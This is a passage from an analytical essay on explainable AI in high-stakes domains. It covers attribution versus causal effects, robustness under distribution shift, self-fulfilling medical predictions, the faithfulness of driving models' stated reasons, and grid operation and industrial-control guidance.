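| | Borrowers | Default rate if phoned | Default rate if not phoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable finances | 200 | 20% | 30% |
| Stable finances | 800 | 4% | 5% |

In the bank's records, 20 per cent of the borrowers it phoned defaulted, against 5 per cent of the others. A model trained on these records, which list the calls but not the borrowers' finances, will predict more defaults among people the bank phoned. An attribution method that used a borrower the bank didn't phone as its baseline would attribute 15 percentage points of extra risk to the call. This describes the model correctly, but in reality unstable finances cause the defaults and the calls prevent some of them.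 If a manager stopped the calls because of this attribution, defaults would rise from 80 to 100.

Statisticians write the difference with a "do" operator, which marks something that somebody brings about instead of merely observing:

P(default | phoned) = 20%

P(default | do(phone)) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%

The second figure is what the default rate would be if the bank phoned everyone. To calculate it, the bank needs to know how much calls help each kind of borrower, not just that they help. It could find out by phoning a random half of its borrowers.

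*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats attribution as a question about how a model turns inputs into an output, so attribution doesn't consider whether the borrower later defaults. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn that it is tempting to assume tools like SHAP also identify what decision-makers should change.

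People misread attributions even when they use them only to describe the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published papers that no standard method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. In the earlier example of the applicant with three missed payments, SHAP attributed 8 points of risk to 4,000 euros of extra debt, or 2 points per 1,000 euros. But a further 1,000 euros of debt would have added 3 points.

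A model can also use a feature only to correct another feature. Suppose a blood test reads high if someone has diabetes or has just eaten a large meal. A good model subtracts the effect of the meal, so for any given reading, a recent large meal lowers the predicted risk. The meal gets a negative attribution, and a patient might conclude that large meals prevent diabetes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) demonstrates such a misleading negative value on simulated diabetes data, and argues that interpreting Shapley values unambiguously requires causal knowledge.

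### Why causes should survive a shift

The argument for building causal knowledge into a model is that causes should keep predicting an outcome when other things change. In a causal model, each variable depends on its direct causes and on chance. A distribution shift changes some of these dependencies but not others. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified model of skin cancer that has two causes and two symptoms. In a population with different skin tones, one symptom may look different and mislead a model that learned from it, while the causes lead to cancer as before, a stability called invariance.

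Invariance brings a guarantee about the worst case, which Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out before testing its assumptions. Among all models f, the one that follows the true causal mechanism minimises

max over Q of E_Q[L(f(X), Y)]

Here L is the loss, and Q ranges over every distribution that intervening on the features X could produce, however drastic the intervention. The guarantee holds only if the data include all the direct causes of the outcome Y and the shift does not alter how they produce Y. Choosing a model for this guarantee protects against severe shifts but sacrifices accuracy when the shift turns out to be mild.

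For example, suppose half the patients in a group of hospitals have a serious lung infection, and a model has to predict which ones. One feature is a cause of the infection and gives the right answer for 75 per cent of patients everywhere. The other is a shortcut, namely whether staff used a portable x-ray machine. It is right for 90 per cent of patients in the training hospitals, where staff take the portable machine to the sickest people. In hospitals that use the machine without regard to how ill people are, it is right only half the time. If a share s of the model's patients comes from such hospitals, the shortcut's accuracy is

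0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s = 0.9 − 0.4s

This average stays above 75 per cent until s reaches 37.5 per cent, so a developer who expects a smaller shift and cares only about average accuracy should keep the shortcut. But the average doesn't show where the errors fall. If a fifth of the patients come from the other hospitals, the shortcut is right for 82 per cent of patients overall, yet its predictions at those hospitals are no better than chance, and the causal feature would be more accurate there.

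Training on both features would not help. If the two features make mistakes independently, the model with the best training accuracy follows the shortcut whenever they disagree, because the shortcut was right more often in training.

### Richens and Everitt's theorem

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent cannot cope with a wide enough range of shifts without causal knowledge. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and its regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible one. If an agent keeps its regret low under a large enough set of shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its goal.

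The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a system decides whether to isolate hospital patients. It gains a point for isolating an infected patient, loses a point for isolating an uninfected one and scores zero for doing nothing, so it should isolate whenever infection is more than 50 per cent likely. An experimenter now tells it that, with probability q, something has eliminated the infection, and that otherwise everyone has been in contact with the virus. If contact leads to infection with probability p, the system should isolate as long as

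(1 − q) × p > 0.5

If the system stops isolating when q passes 0.375, then p must be 0.5/0.625, or 80 per cent. The experimenter learns how strongly contact causes infection just by watching the system's choices. Richens and Everitt show that enough such questions recover the whole causal model, including relations between variables that the agent never observes. The recovery is exact if the agent always chooses perfectly. If the agent has a little regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to that regret, and weak causal links may be missed.

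They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after a shift. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To assess them well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI needs the same knowledge to do the job equally well.

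The proof makes the demanding assumption that the agent does well under every mixture of simple interventions on every variable in its environment, apart from its own decision. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions, and excludes a few finely balanced environments in which some variable has no effect on which decision is best. The proof further assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred, but this is less restrictive than it looks, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder and requires at least the same knowledge.

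Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret, rather than low regret on every task. Nayebi's agents in effect bet on how often an action will lead to a given result in n attempts. To bet well, an agent must estimate the probability of that result well, and more precisely as n grows. With a single attempt, an agent can do well without an accurate model.

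Nayebi also proves a limit that matters for explaining individual cases. Suppose half of all patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. An agent could know the average effect of every action and still be unable to tell these possibilities apart, so it could not determine whether a particular patient who died after taking the drug would have lived without it.

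Richens and Everitt conclude that anyone can extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently robust controller. That would be very useful for high-stakes systems, but it requires knowing the controller's decisions under a huge range of interventions. A controller known to handle all of them well would already have passed a far harder test than any in current use. The theorem supports the claim that robustness and causal knowledge go together, provided that the range of shifts is wide enough, but it gives no reason to think that explaining a fragile model would make it robust.

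### Tests on real data

Real shifts may be much narrower. Nastl and Hardt looked at 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several places or groups of people. They sorted the features by how they relate to the outcome. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causal, obesity as "arguably causal" because treatment for diabetes can also make people gain weight, and high blood pressure as a consequence of the disease. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested them on groups left out of the training data.

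Nastl and Hardt found no task in which models using only the causal features were more accurate on the new groups than models using all the features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal-feature models did little more than give the most common answer every time. They lost less accuracy than the full models in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because they always gave the same answer. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in all five tasks that included such consequences. Training methods that search for invariant relations did not help either.

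This is strong evidence against Varshney and Alemzadeh's proposal to use only causal features as one way to design out hazards. A model that always predicts survival is perfectly stable but useless to a hospital. However, the comparison put causal features at a disadvantage, because Nastl and Hardt included only those they were almost sure were causal. For hospital deaths, these were 5 of 7,491 features, which are unlikely to capture all the causes of death. Models using the broader "arguably causal" sets performed much closer to the full models, but the sepsis set contained 39 of the 40 features, so it was barely a test of restricting a model to causal features.

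The replies mostly explain the result without overturning it. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) point out that many of the supposedly causal features, including race in the income-prediction task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between groups. For many non-causal features, that relation barely changed. The theory guarantees stability only for a complete causal mechanism, so either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or the data lacked other causes.

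Machlanski and colleagues show with simulated data when causal features do win. In a simple version of their set-up, the outcome is

y = x + s × r + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a non-causal one, and s is the strength of r's relation to the outcome. All three terms on the right vary independently around zero, and x, r and the noise each have a variance of 1. In training, s = 1. A model that uses both features has an average squared error of (1 − s)² + 1 in use, and one that uses only x has s² + 1. The two are equal at s = 0.5, so the shortcut has to lose more than half its strength before the causal model is better. If the relation reverses completely, to s = −1, the errors are 5 and 2.

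Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a data set can show the value of causal methods only if its shortcuts reverse or weaken enough outside the training data. Machlanski and colleagues found little or no such change in the tasks they examined. Nastl and Hardt had themselves noted that causal features need a strong shift to outperform other features, and that shifts in ordinary tabular data may be little more than a different mix of the same kinds of people. In that case, the best predictor for one group is also the best for another.

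Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that non-causal features can improve predictions when there are hidden confounders, which are unmeasured causes of both the features and the outcome. If a hidden confounder differs between places, the relation between measured causes and outcome can differ too, and a model trained on pooled data may even get its direction wrong. A non-causal feature can help by carrying information about the confounder. In their 2026 conference slides, boosted trees predicted 69.9 per cent of shifted cases correctly with causal features, 76.7 per cent with arguably causal ones and 77.0 per cent with all features. A well-known method for learning invariant relations reached only 64.9 per cent with all features.

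A more favourable result comes from *CAFE* (2026), which uses an approximate causal structure to guide how it builds new features. In tests that changed the data but left causal mechanisms intact, its performance fell a third to a quarter as much as that of the best correlation-based methods. Causal methods depend on those mechanisms staying intact, so the tests suited them, but CAFE also kept 91 to 95 per cent of its performance on census data when it moved from California to other states or from 2014 to 2018. Causal knowledge may therefore be more useful as a guide than as a reason to discard all non-causal information.

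A hospital that can collect some of its own data can test models on them instead of guessing how large the shift will be. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear models, that a few local cases are enough to choose between candidate models if their accuracies differ enough, and that no method can choose reliably if the difference is too small. Suppose the hospital tries the two lung infection models on 100 of its own patients, and the shortcut's true accuracy there is 60 per cent. Chance would make the measured gap vary with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the true gap of 15 points would usually show. A gap of 3 points would not, but choosing the worse model would then make little difference to accuracy. The choice is harder when a shift arrives without warning, because there are no local data yet.

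### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A hospital can often predict deaths without causal knowledge, but it needs that knowledge much more when it uses the predictions to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most from it.

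Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the figures are as follows.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 68 | 50 | 0.59 |

The hospital's policy causes 25 deaths within six months. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, still rises from 0.60 to 0.73 because the policy widens the gap between the two groups. The opposite policy would have halved the number of treatments and caused two deaths, but the AUC would have fallen slightly, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the more harmful policy.

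This happened even though the model was explainable and used a causal feature. Anyone can read its rule, which relies on one number, and fast growth does kill patients. To choose well, the hospital needed to know how much radiotherapy adds to survival in each group, which is 2 percentage points for slow-growing tumours and 25 for fast-growing ones. It could not learn this from its records, because every patient in them had received radiotherapy.

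van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the pattern is not a freak of chosen numbers. If a hospital used to treat everyone, the treatment helps every group and the hospital now treats only those with good prospects, the AUC never falls, although patients who lose the treatment do worse. In their simulations, harmful policies of this sort arose without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The reverse also happens. If doctors start giving preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have one, and a useful model begins to look inaccurate. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy that treated everyone or no one, so real hospitals will be messier.

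Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is no more reliable as a sign of success. In the example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50 per cent chance of survival and only 25 per cent survived, so a calibration check would at least have revealed a problem. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after it is introduced only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where the treatment has no effect, so any model that helps patients must also lose its calibration.

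The danger is realistic because doctors do withhold treatment based on predictions. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores partly to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment they expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. ECMO uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. The patients denied it could include people who have had stem-cell transplants. If better machines later raised these patients' chance of survival to 30 per cent, the hospital would never find out, because none of them would receive ECMO.

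Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) counts their cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction changed how they died, though not whether they died. The hospital learns nothing from such deaths, because it cannot distinguish them from deaths that treatment would have prevented. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that when a system learns from new data, it should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would slow the feedback, but the remaining evidence would come partly from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, perhaps because those patients looked stronger than the rest.

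A better remedy is a trial in which only some doctors, chosen at random, get the model, as London asked for and van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend. Developers can also build models that predict what will happen under each treatment, but this takes data from large randomised trials or records of every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and few hospitals have either. At the least, a developer can state which treatment a prediction assumes. If the hospital's doctors had seen a 50 per cent chance of survival labelled "with radiotherapy", they would have had an obvious reason to ask what the chance was without it.

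## What explanations are used for in transport and on power grids

Doctors usually have at least a few minutes to consider a prediction. In transport and on power grids, a system's output may take effect in a tenth of a second, or engineers may have a month to examine it. Before a system goes into service, engineers want to know whether it has learned something that will fail. Pilots and control-room staff want to know what to do now. Accident investigators want to know why something went wrong, and may have a year to find out. An explanation that helps one of these readers can be useless to the others, so any claim that explanations make high-stakes systems reliable needs to specify who will read them and when.

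### Two kinds of explanation in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations by their readers in its guidance on machine learning. It places "development & post-ops AI explainability" under AI assurance, which covers the evidence that developers have built a system properly. It places "AI operational explainability", which is for the people using the system, under human factors. This groups investigators with engineers, since both study a system when nobody is waiting for its output.

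Suppose a camera system guides an aircraft towards a runway. During development, engineers could study heat maps for thousands of test images to see whether its network recognises runways by their painted markings or by the grass beside them. A pilot a few seconds from landing needs to know that low sun is blinding the camera and that the system's estimate of the aircraft's position is now uncertain. A heat map would be no use to her at that point. EASA therefore asks developers, in its guidance, to decide when an explanation should appear, given how urgent the situation is.

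If the aircraft lands short of the runway, investigators will want the camera images, the system's outputs and whatever the crew saw on their screens. They can apply a post hoc method after the accident, but only if the developers decided years earlier to record the data it needs.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for rules on AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and the public had three months to comment. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, tie the work to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying it will classify systems by their level of authority and also consider their impact on safety when deciding how much assurance they need. EASA plans a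 second proposal to connect these general rules to existing aviation law.

It is better to classify systems by both authority and safety than by stakes alone. A system that advises a pilot and one that flies the aircraft may be equally dangerous when they fail, but only the pilot who receives advice can use an explanation during the flight.

### Advice for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have more time than pilots. They often see several minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close, and they can usually solve the problem safely in several ways, such as turning either aircraft or telling one to climb. A controller may therefore reject safe advice merely because she would have done something else.

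In 2014 Hilburn, Westin and Borst recorded how 16 air traffic controllers solved a set of conflicts, and later presented some of those solutions to them as a computer's advice. Controllers accepted their own disguised solutions more often than their colleagues', though they also rejected some of their own. Some apparent distrust of a machine is therefore a preference for one's own methods, which explaining the machine would not necessarily remove.

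The European project MAHALO set out to separate the effects of conformance (how familiar the advice is) and transparency (how understandable it is). *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* gives each combination of the two a nickname. For example, a system that does strange things for reasons the controller understands is "peculiar", and one that does the right thing for no visible reason is "confusing".

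*Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes simulations that MAHALO ran with 35 working controllers in two EU countries. The controllers first solved conflicts alone, so that the system could learn their habits. They then received advice that matched their own style, matched the group's average style, or was optimised by the system. The display showed the advice as a simple line, a richer diagram, or a diagram with text. Because the type of advice and the display varied separately, researchers can compare, say, the same unfamiliar advice with and without text. A survey of satisfied users could not separate the effects of the advice and the display, because users might like a system for either.

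Making advice too familiar may be a mistake, because a system that imitates a controller's habits will also imitate her bad ones, and she will probably agree with it. To catch her mistakes, a system has to recommend something she would not have done and give a reason she can check. A peculiar system, in MAHALO's terms, may therefore be more valuable than a familiar one, even if controllers like it less.

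Another European project, TAPAS, tested explanations for resolving conflicts between aircraft and for balancing traffic against capacity, a task that is not safety-critical. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, reports "impressive user acceptance". Like the loan officers' trust, this acceptance does not show whether controllers would reject wrong advice.

### What a car's records can show after a crash

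In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct what its software had done. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but then delayed braking for a second, as the designers had programmed it to do to prevent false alarms. The safety driver had been watching a video on a phone and did not react in time.

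The investigators could find all this because Uber had built the software from separate parts. One part classified objects, another predicted their paths and another planned the car's response, so a record of what passed between them faithfully explained what the car did. Many newer driving systems use a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. A recorder can store the images, the path and the car's speed and braking, which show what was visible and what the car did, but not which of the visible things caused it to act that way.

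Investigators can still test for causes if the manufacturer has kept the exact version of the software. For example, they can edit a cyclist out of the recorded images, run the network again and see whether the path changes. This takes time and skill, and it only reveals causes that somebody has thought to test for. The work would be much easier if the software had recorded the reasons for its decisions during the drive.

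### Cars that state their reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre, and then plans the car's path for about the next six seconds. For example, it might write that the car is slowing because the light ahead is red. Since the text comes before the path and feeds into it, the reason could in principle influence what the car does, unlike an explanation added afterwards.

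To teach the model to give reasons, Nvidia labelled 700,000 video clips of human driving. For a sudden event, the label applies to a moment about half a second before the driver did something new, such as braking. The annotator lists possible causes from the two seconds before that moment, so that the reason cannot include something the driver had not yet seen. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes a sentence linking the cause to the decision. Language models labelled most of the clips in a similar way.

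Nobody asked the drivers why they braked, so the labels are themselves post hoc explanations. A model that learned them perfectly would give a plausible account of what a human driver might have been thinking, but that account might not describe the model's own decision.

Nvidia addressed part of this question by checking whether the reason matches the path. A program translates the planned path into basic actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended actions from the text. The score is 1 if both speed and steering agree, and 0 if either differs or the program cannot interpret the text. Nvidia also had another AI model grade each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. The table shows how the results changed as Nvidia added rewards to the training of a small version of the model.

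| Training | Grade for reasons | Average match with path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the labelled clips | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Adding a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Adding a reward for matching as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Adding a reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good reasons made the reasons much better but a worse guide to what the car would do. A company that judged the model by reading its reasons would have thought the model was becoming more transparent. The reward for matching fixed most of this, but about one case in six still failed the test. Because Nvidia used the same kind of test in training as in the final measurement, the model may also have learned to write sentences that the program could easily match.

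Stating reasons seems to help this model drive. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, a version that wrote reasons left the road in 11 per cent of cases, against 17 per cent for one that only planned paths. But good driving doesn't require stated reasons. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a network with 68 million parameters that did better than Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator, though Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters, about 150 times as many. If a much smaller network can drive at least as well, the case for stated reasons depends more on what people can learn from them.

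Passengers will not learn much from the reasons, because the model can produce a new plan about ten times a second. Each plan took 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 milliseconds to write the reason. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about a metre in those 70 milliseconds. The computers inside cars are more limited, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about running such models on them. Developers who need a faster response will be tempted to shorten the reasons or leave them out.

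### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

How well a driving model's stated reasons match the car's path doesn't show whether they influence it. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that the reasons written by a model called ORION usually agreed with its driving, but changing them made no real difference to what it did. Alpamayo 1.5's reasons agreed with its driving less often, yet changing them did affect the driving. An investigator who checked only for agreement would have wrongly trusted ORION over Alpamayo 1.5.

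Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured the size of this influence. They kept the images the same and edited the model's text, for example by replacing "nudge right" with "nudge left". To exclude the effect of rewording alone, they subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase. The edit with the largest effect moved Alpamayo 1.5's planned path by 0.64 metres on average, while blanking all the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. They conclude that the link between reasons and actions is weak.

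That comparison is rather harsh. Blinding a car is about as drastic a change as possible, whereas a nudge within a lane may be well under a metre, so 0.64 metres could be as much as the edited sentence called for. Manalu and colleagues' other result looks worse for Nvidia. When Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly below the half expected by chance. For another model, AutoVLA, the path matched the text in 187 of 202 scenes from a different set. But the test checked only the side on which the path ended. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it was pointing, so the Alpamayo result probably exaggerates the mismatch.

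Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) took the shape of the road into account in *Drive the Thoughts*. They studied 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons by hand and judged 50 unreliable, mostly because they cited something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. For 26 of the 100 reliable reasons, the planned path did something different. Only 74 of the 150 outputs (49 per cent) combined a reliable reason with a path that followed it.

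The reasons were also worst for lane changes, where people would need them most. Only 16 of 42 were sound, compared with 61 of 75 when the car stayed in its lane. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving. One person also labelled most of the cases alone. Even so, an investigator who reads that a car changed lanes because of a gap in the traffic should check that the gap existed.

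An unfaithful reason can still be useful as a warning. When the reason was sound, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted it were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. A car could compare its reason with its path, and slow down or switch to a simpler controller when the two conflicted. In this sample, a perfect check for contradictions would have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms. Yu and colleagues' automatic checks were less accurate, though they improved when the input showed the path relative to the lane. People had also removed the unsound reasons beforehand, which nobody could do in a moving car.

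Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain that a match between a model's reason and its path can never prove the reason is faithful, because the model could choose the path from the images alone and then write a sentence that fits. In 200 scenes, they found that further training often improved Alpamayo's paths while its reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with rewards for reasons that described the scene correctly and followed logically from one step to the next. On synthetic images of rare situations, it responded to changes in the scene 1.6 times as well as a leading model. This gives some support to the first view's idea that better explanations and robustness go together, but the test used only synthetic images, and the reward still could not show what the model relied on.

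All these tests used earlier versions of Alpamayo. TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* reports that Nvidia opened a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use in August 2026, and that the reasons the model gives for its decisions are supposed to help developers verify them. A carmaker that wants to use the reasons this way should first repeat the tests on the new model. After a crash, an investigator can use the reasons to choose which object to edit out of the images first.

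### When a power line fails

Grid operators have a much better way to check a recommendation. They follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid of N components to keep working after losing any one of them. If a line fails, its power immediately flows along the remaining lines. If those lines can't carry it, they may overheat and switch off too, which pushes more power onto the rest and can black out a whole region.

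In a common simplification, the power flowing along a line is

flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the phase angles of the voltage at the two ends of the line, and the difference between them is how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of that at the other. The line's reactance, x, is its opposition to alternating current. Lines that connect the same two places have the same difference in angle, so a line with twice the reactance of another carries half as much power.

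Suppose a city draws 500 megawatts through three lines. Lines 1 and 2 each have a reactance of 1, and line 3, which takes a longer route, has a reactance of 2. A spare line, also with a reactance of 2, is normally disconnected. The table shows the flows in megawatts.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Spare line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 350 | 350 | 350 | 200 |
| Normal operation | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
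| Line 1 fails | 0 | 333 | 167 | 0 |
| The operator connects the spare line | 0 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Line 2 then fails as well | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

When line 1 fails, customers keep their power, as the rule requires. But the grid would not survive losing line 2 as well, because all 500 megawatts would then flow through line 3. The operator has to make the grid secure again, typically within about half an hour. An AI system recommends connecting the spare line and explains that this will relieve line 2 and keep every line within its limit.

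The explanation is true and may also be faithful, but the recommendation is still not good enough, as the last row shows. If line 2 failed next, the spare line would have to carry 250 megawatts, 50 more than its limit. A power-flow simulation, which calculates these flows for the whole grid, would reveal this quickly, whether or not the AI system had explained its recommendation. The operator could then try connecting the spare line and raising the output of a power station inside the city by 120 megawatts. The lines would have to supply only 380 megawatts, so if line 2 failed, line 3 and the spare line would carry 190 each, within their limits.

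Engineers know the laws that govern electricity, so a power-flow program can calculate how current will divide between two lines, whereas a driving simulator has to rely on assumptions about what a cyclist will do. Explaining the AI system's reasoning therefore matters less to a grid operator than showing her what would happen if she followed its advice.

The simulation is reliable only if its information about the grid is correct. Before the blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, a regional operator's software lacked the correct status of lines that had gone out of service, so it could not reliably assess what another failure would do. An AI system that used the same data would make the same mistake, and the simulation would approve its advice. A short explanation could help here. If the system reported that its advice depended on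 the spare line, an operator who knew that a repair crew had just disconnected that line would reject the advice at once.

### Explanations for grid engineers and operators

Grid planners have more use for model explanations than operators do, because they want to learn what generally threatens the grid. An early example is *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI* (2021), in which Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut studied the frequency of three European grids. Alternating current in Europe should stay at a steady 50 cycles a second. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less, and large deviations can damage equipment or cause blackouts.

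Kruse and colleagues trained models made of many decision trees to predict how stable a power grid's frequency would be, using data such as demand, prices and the output of different kinds of power station. They used SHAP to see which features the predictions depended on. Rapid changes in demand and generation generally mattered. Forecast errors played a major role in the Nordic grid, and renewable power was central only in the British one.

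These results describe the models and don't prove what causes the deviations, but engineers have an independent reason to believe the attribution for changes in generation. They already understood that power stations tend to change their output on the hour, when a new trading period begins, while demand changes smoothly, so supply and demand briefly don't match. The Nordic result is a good reason to test whether better forecasts would steady the frequency there.

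Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that control room operators now face more information and more uncertainty than existing tools can help them manage. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos add in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026) that variable wind and solar output overloads lines more often and narrows safety margins. An explanation that takes long to read would add to the workload that the assistant is supposed to reduce.

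AI4REALNET, a European project that covers grids, railways and air traffic, is probably the largest current effort to test such assistants. It has a budget of about 4 million euros and runs until March 2027, according to the project's slides (AI4REALNET, 2026). Its researchers have drawn up 62 measures and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS. Software simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures, and tests with people cover their workload, their trust and how usable they find the system.

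Trials on simulated power grids could measure how often people catch an AI system's errors, which is hard to do in medicine. Medical researchers first have to establish the right diagnosis, which can take a panel of experts. On a simulated grid, researchers can calculate which recommendations would overload a line. They could mix bad recommendations with good ones and count how many bad ones operators stop when they see only the recommendation, when they also see a reason, and when they see the results of a power-flow simulation. If the argument about checking is right, the simulation results should help most.

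### Official advice on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint, voluntary advice for companies that run power grids, waterworks and other essential services. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment.

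CISA and its partners list a lack of explainability among the risks of AI, chiefly because it makes errors harder to diagnose and correct and systems harder to audit. They expect plants to take longer to recover from failures as a result. These problems affect engineers and investigators even where an explanation would not improve operators' decisions.

The agencies recommend interpretable models or explanation tools where possible, but call it "an open question" whether such tools would be adequate for industrial control. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their main concern is reliability, since a language model can output a made-up reading or fact. A fluent explanation would not prevent such errors and might make them harder to notice.

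Much of the advice is about what to do when nobody understands the system well enough. Companies should limit what the AI may do, check its output against other sensors, and be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They should keep a person involved in critical decisions, and take particular care with systems that change equipment settings directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. They should also log the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions for investigators. The logs should record the AI under an identity that distinguishes it from human users and other machines.

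Keeping a person involved works only when a decision is slow enough. When lightning strikes a power line, a protective device has to disconnect the line within roughly a tenth of a second, so no operator can approve the decision. Engineers have to test the device beforehand, and investigators have to rely on the log afterwards. Article 86 of the AI Act does not let people who lose power in a blackout demand an explanation, so they depend mainly on the operator's records and the investigators for one.

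Maintenance allows far more time. CISA and its partners give the example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance, and they want companies to compare its false alarms with real failures. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators, 10 of which will fail within 30 days. If the system detects 9 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, it will raise about 29 alarms, and fewer than a third will be real. If an alarm includes an explanation, such as an unusual vibration in a particular bearing, an engineer knows where to look and has weeks to open the machine and check whether the explanation is right.

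## How to decide how much explanation a system must provide

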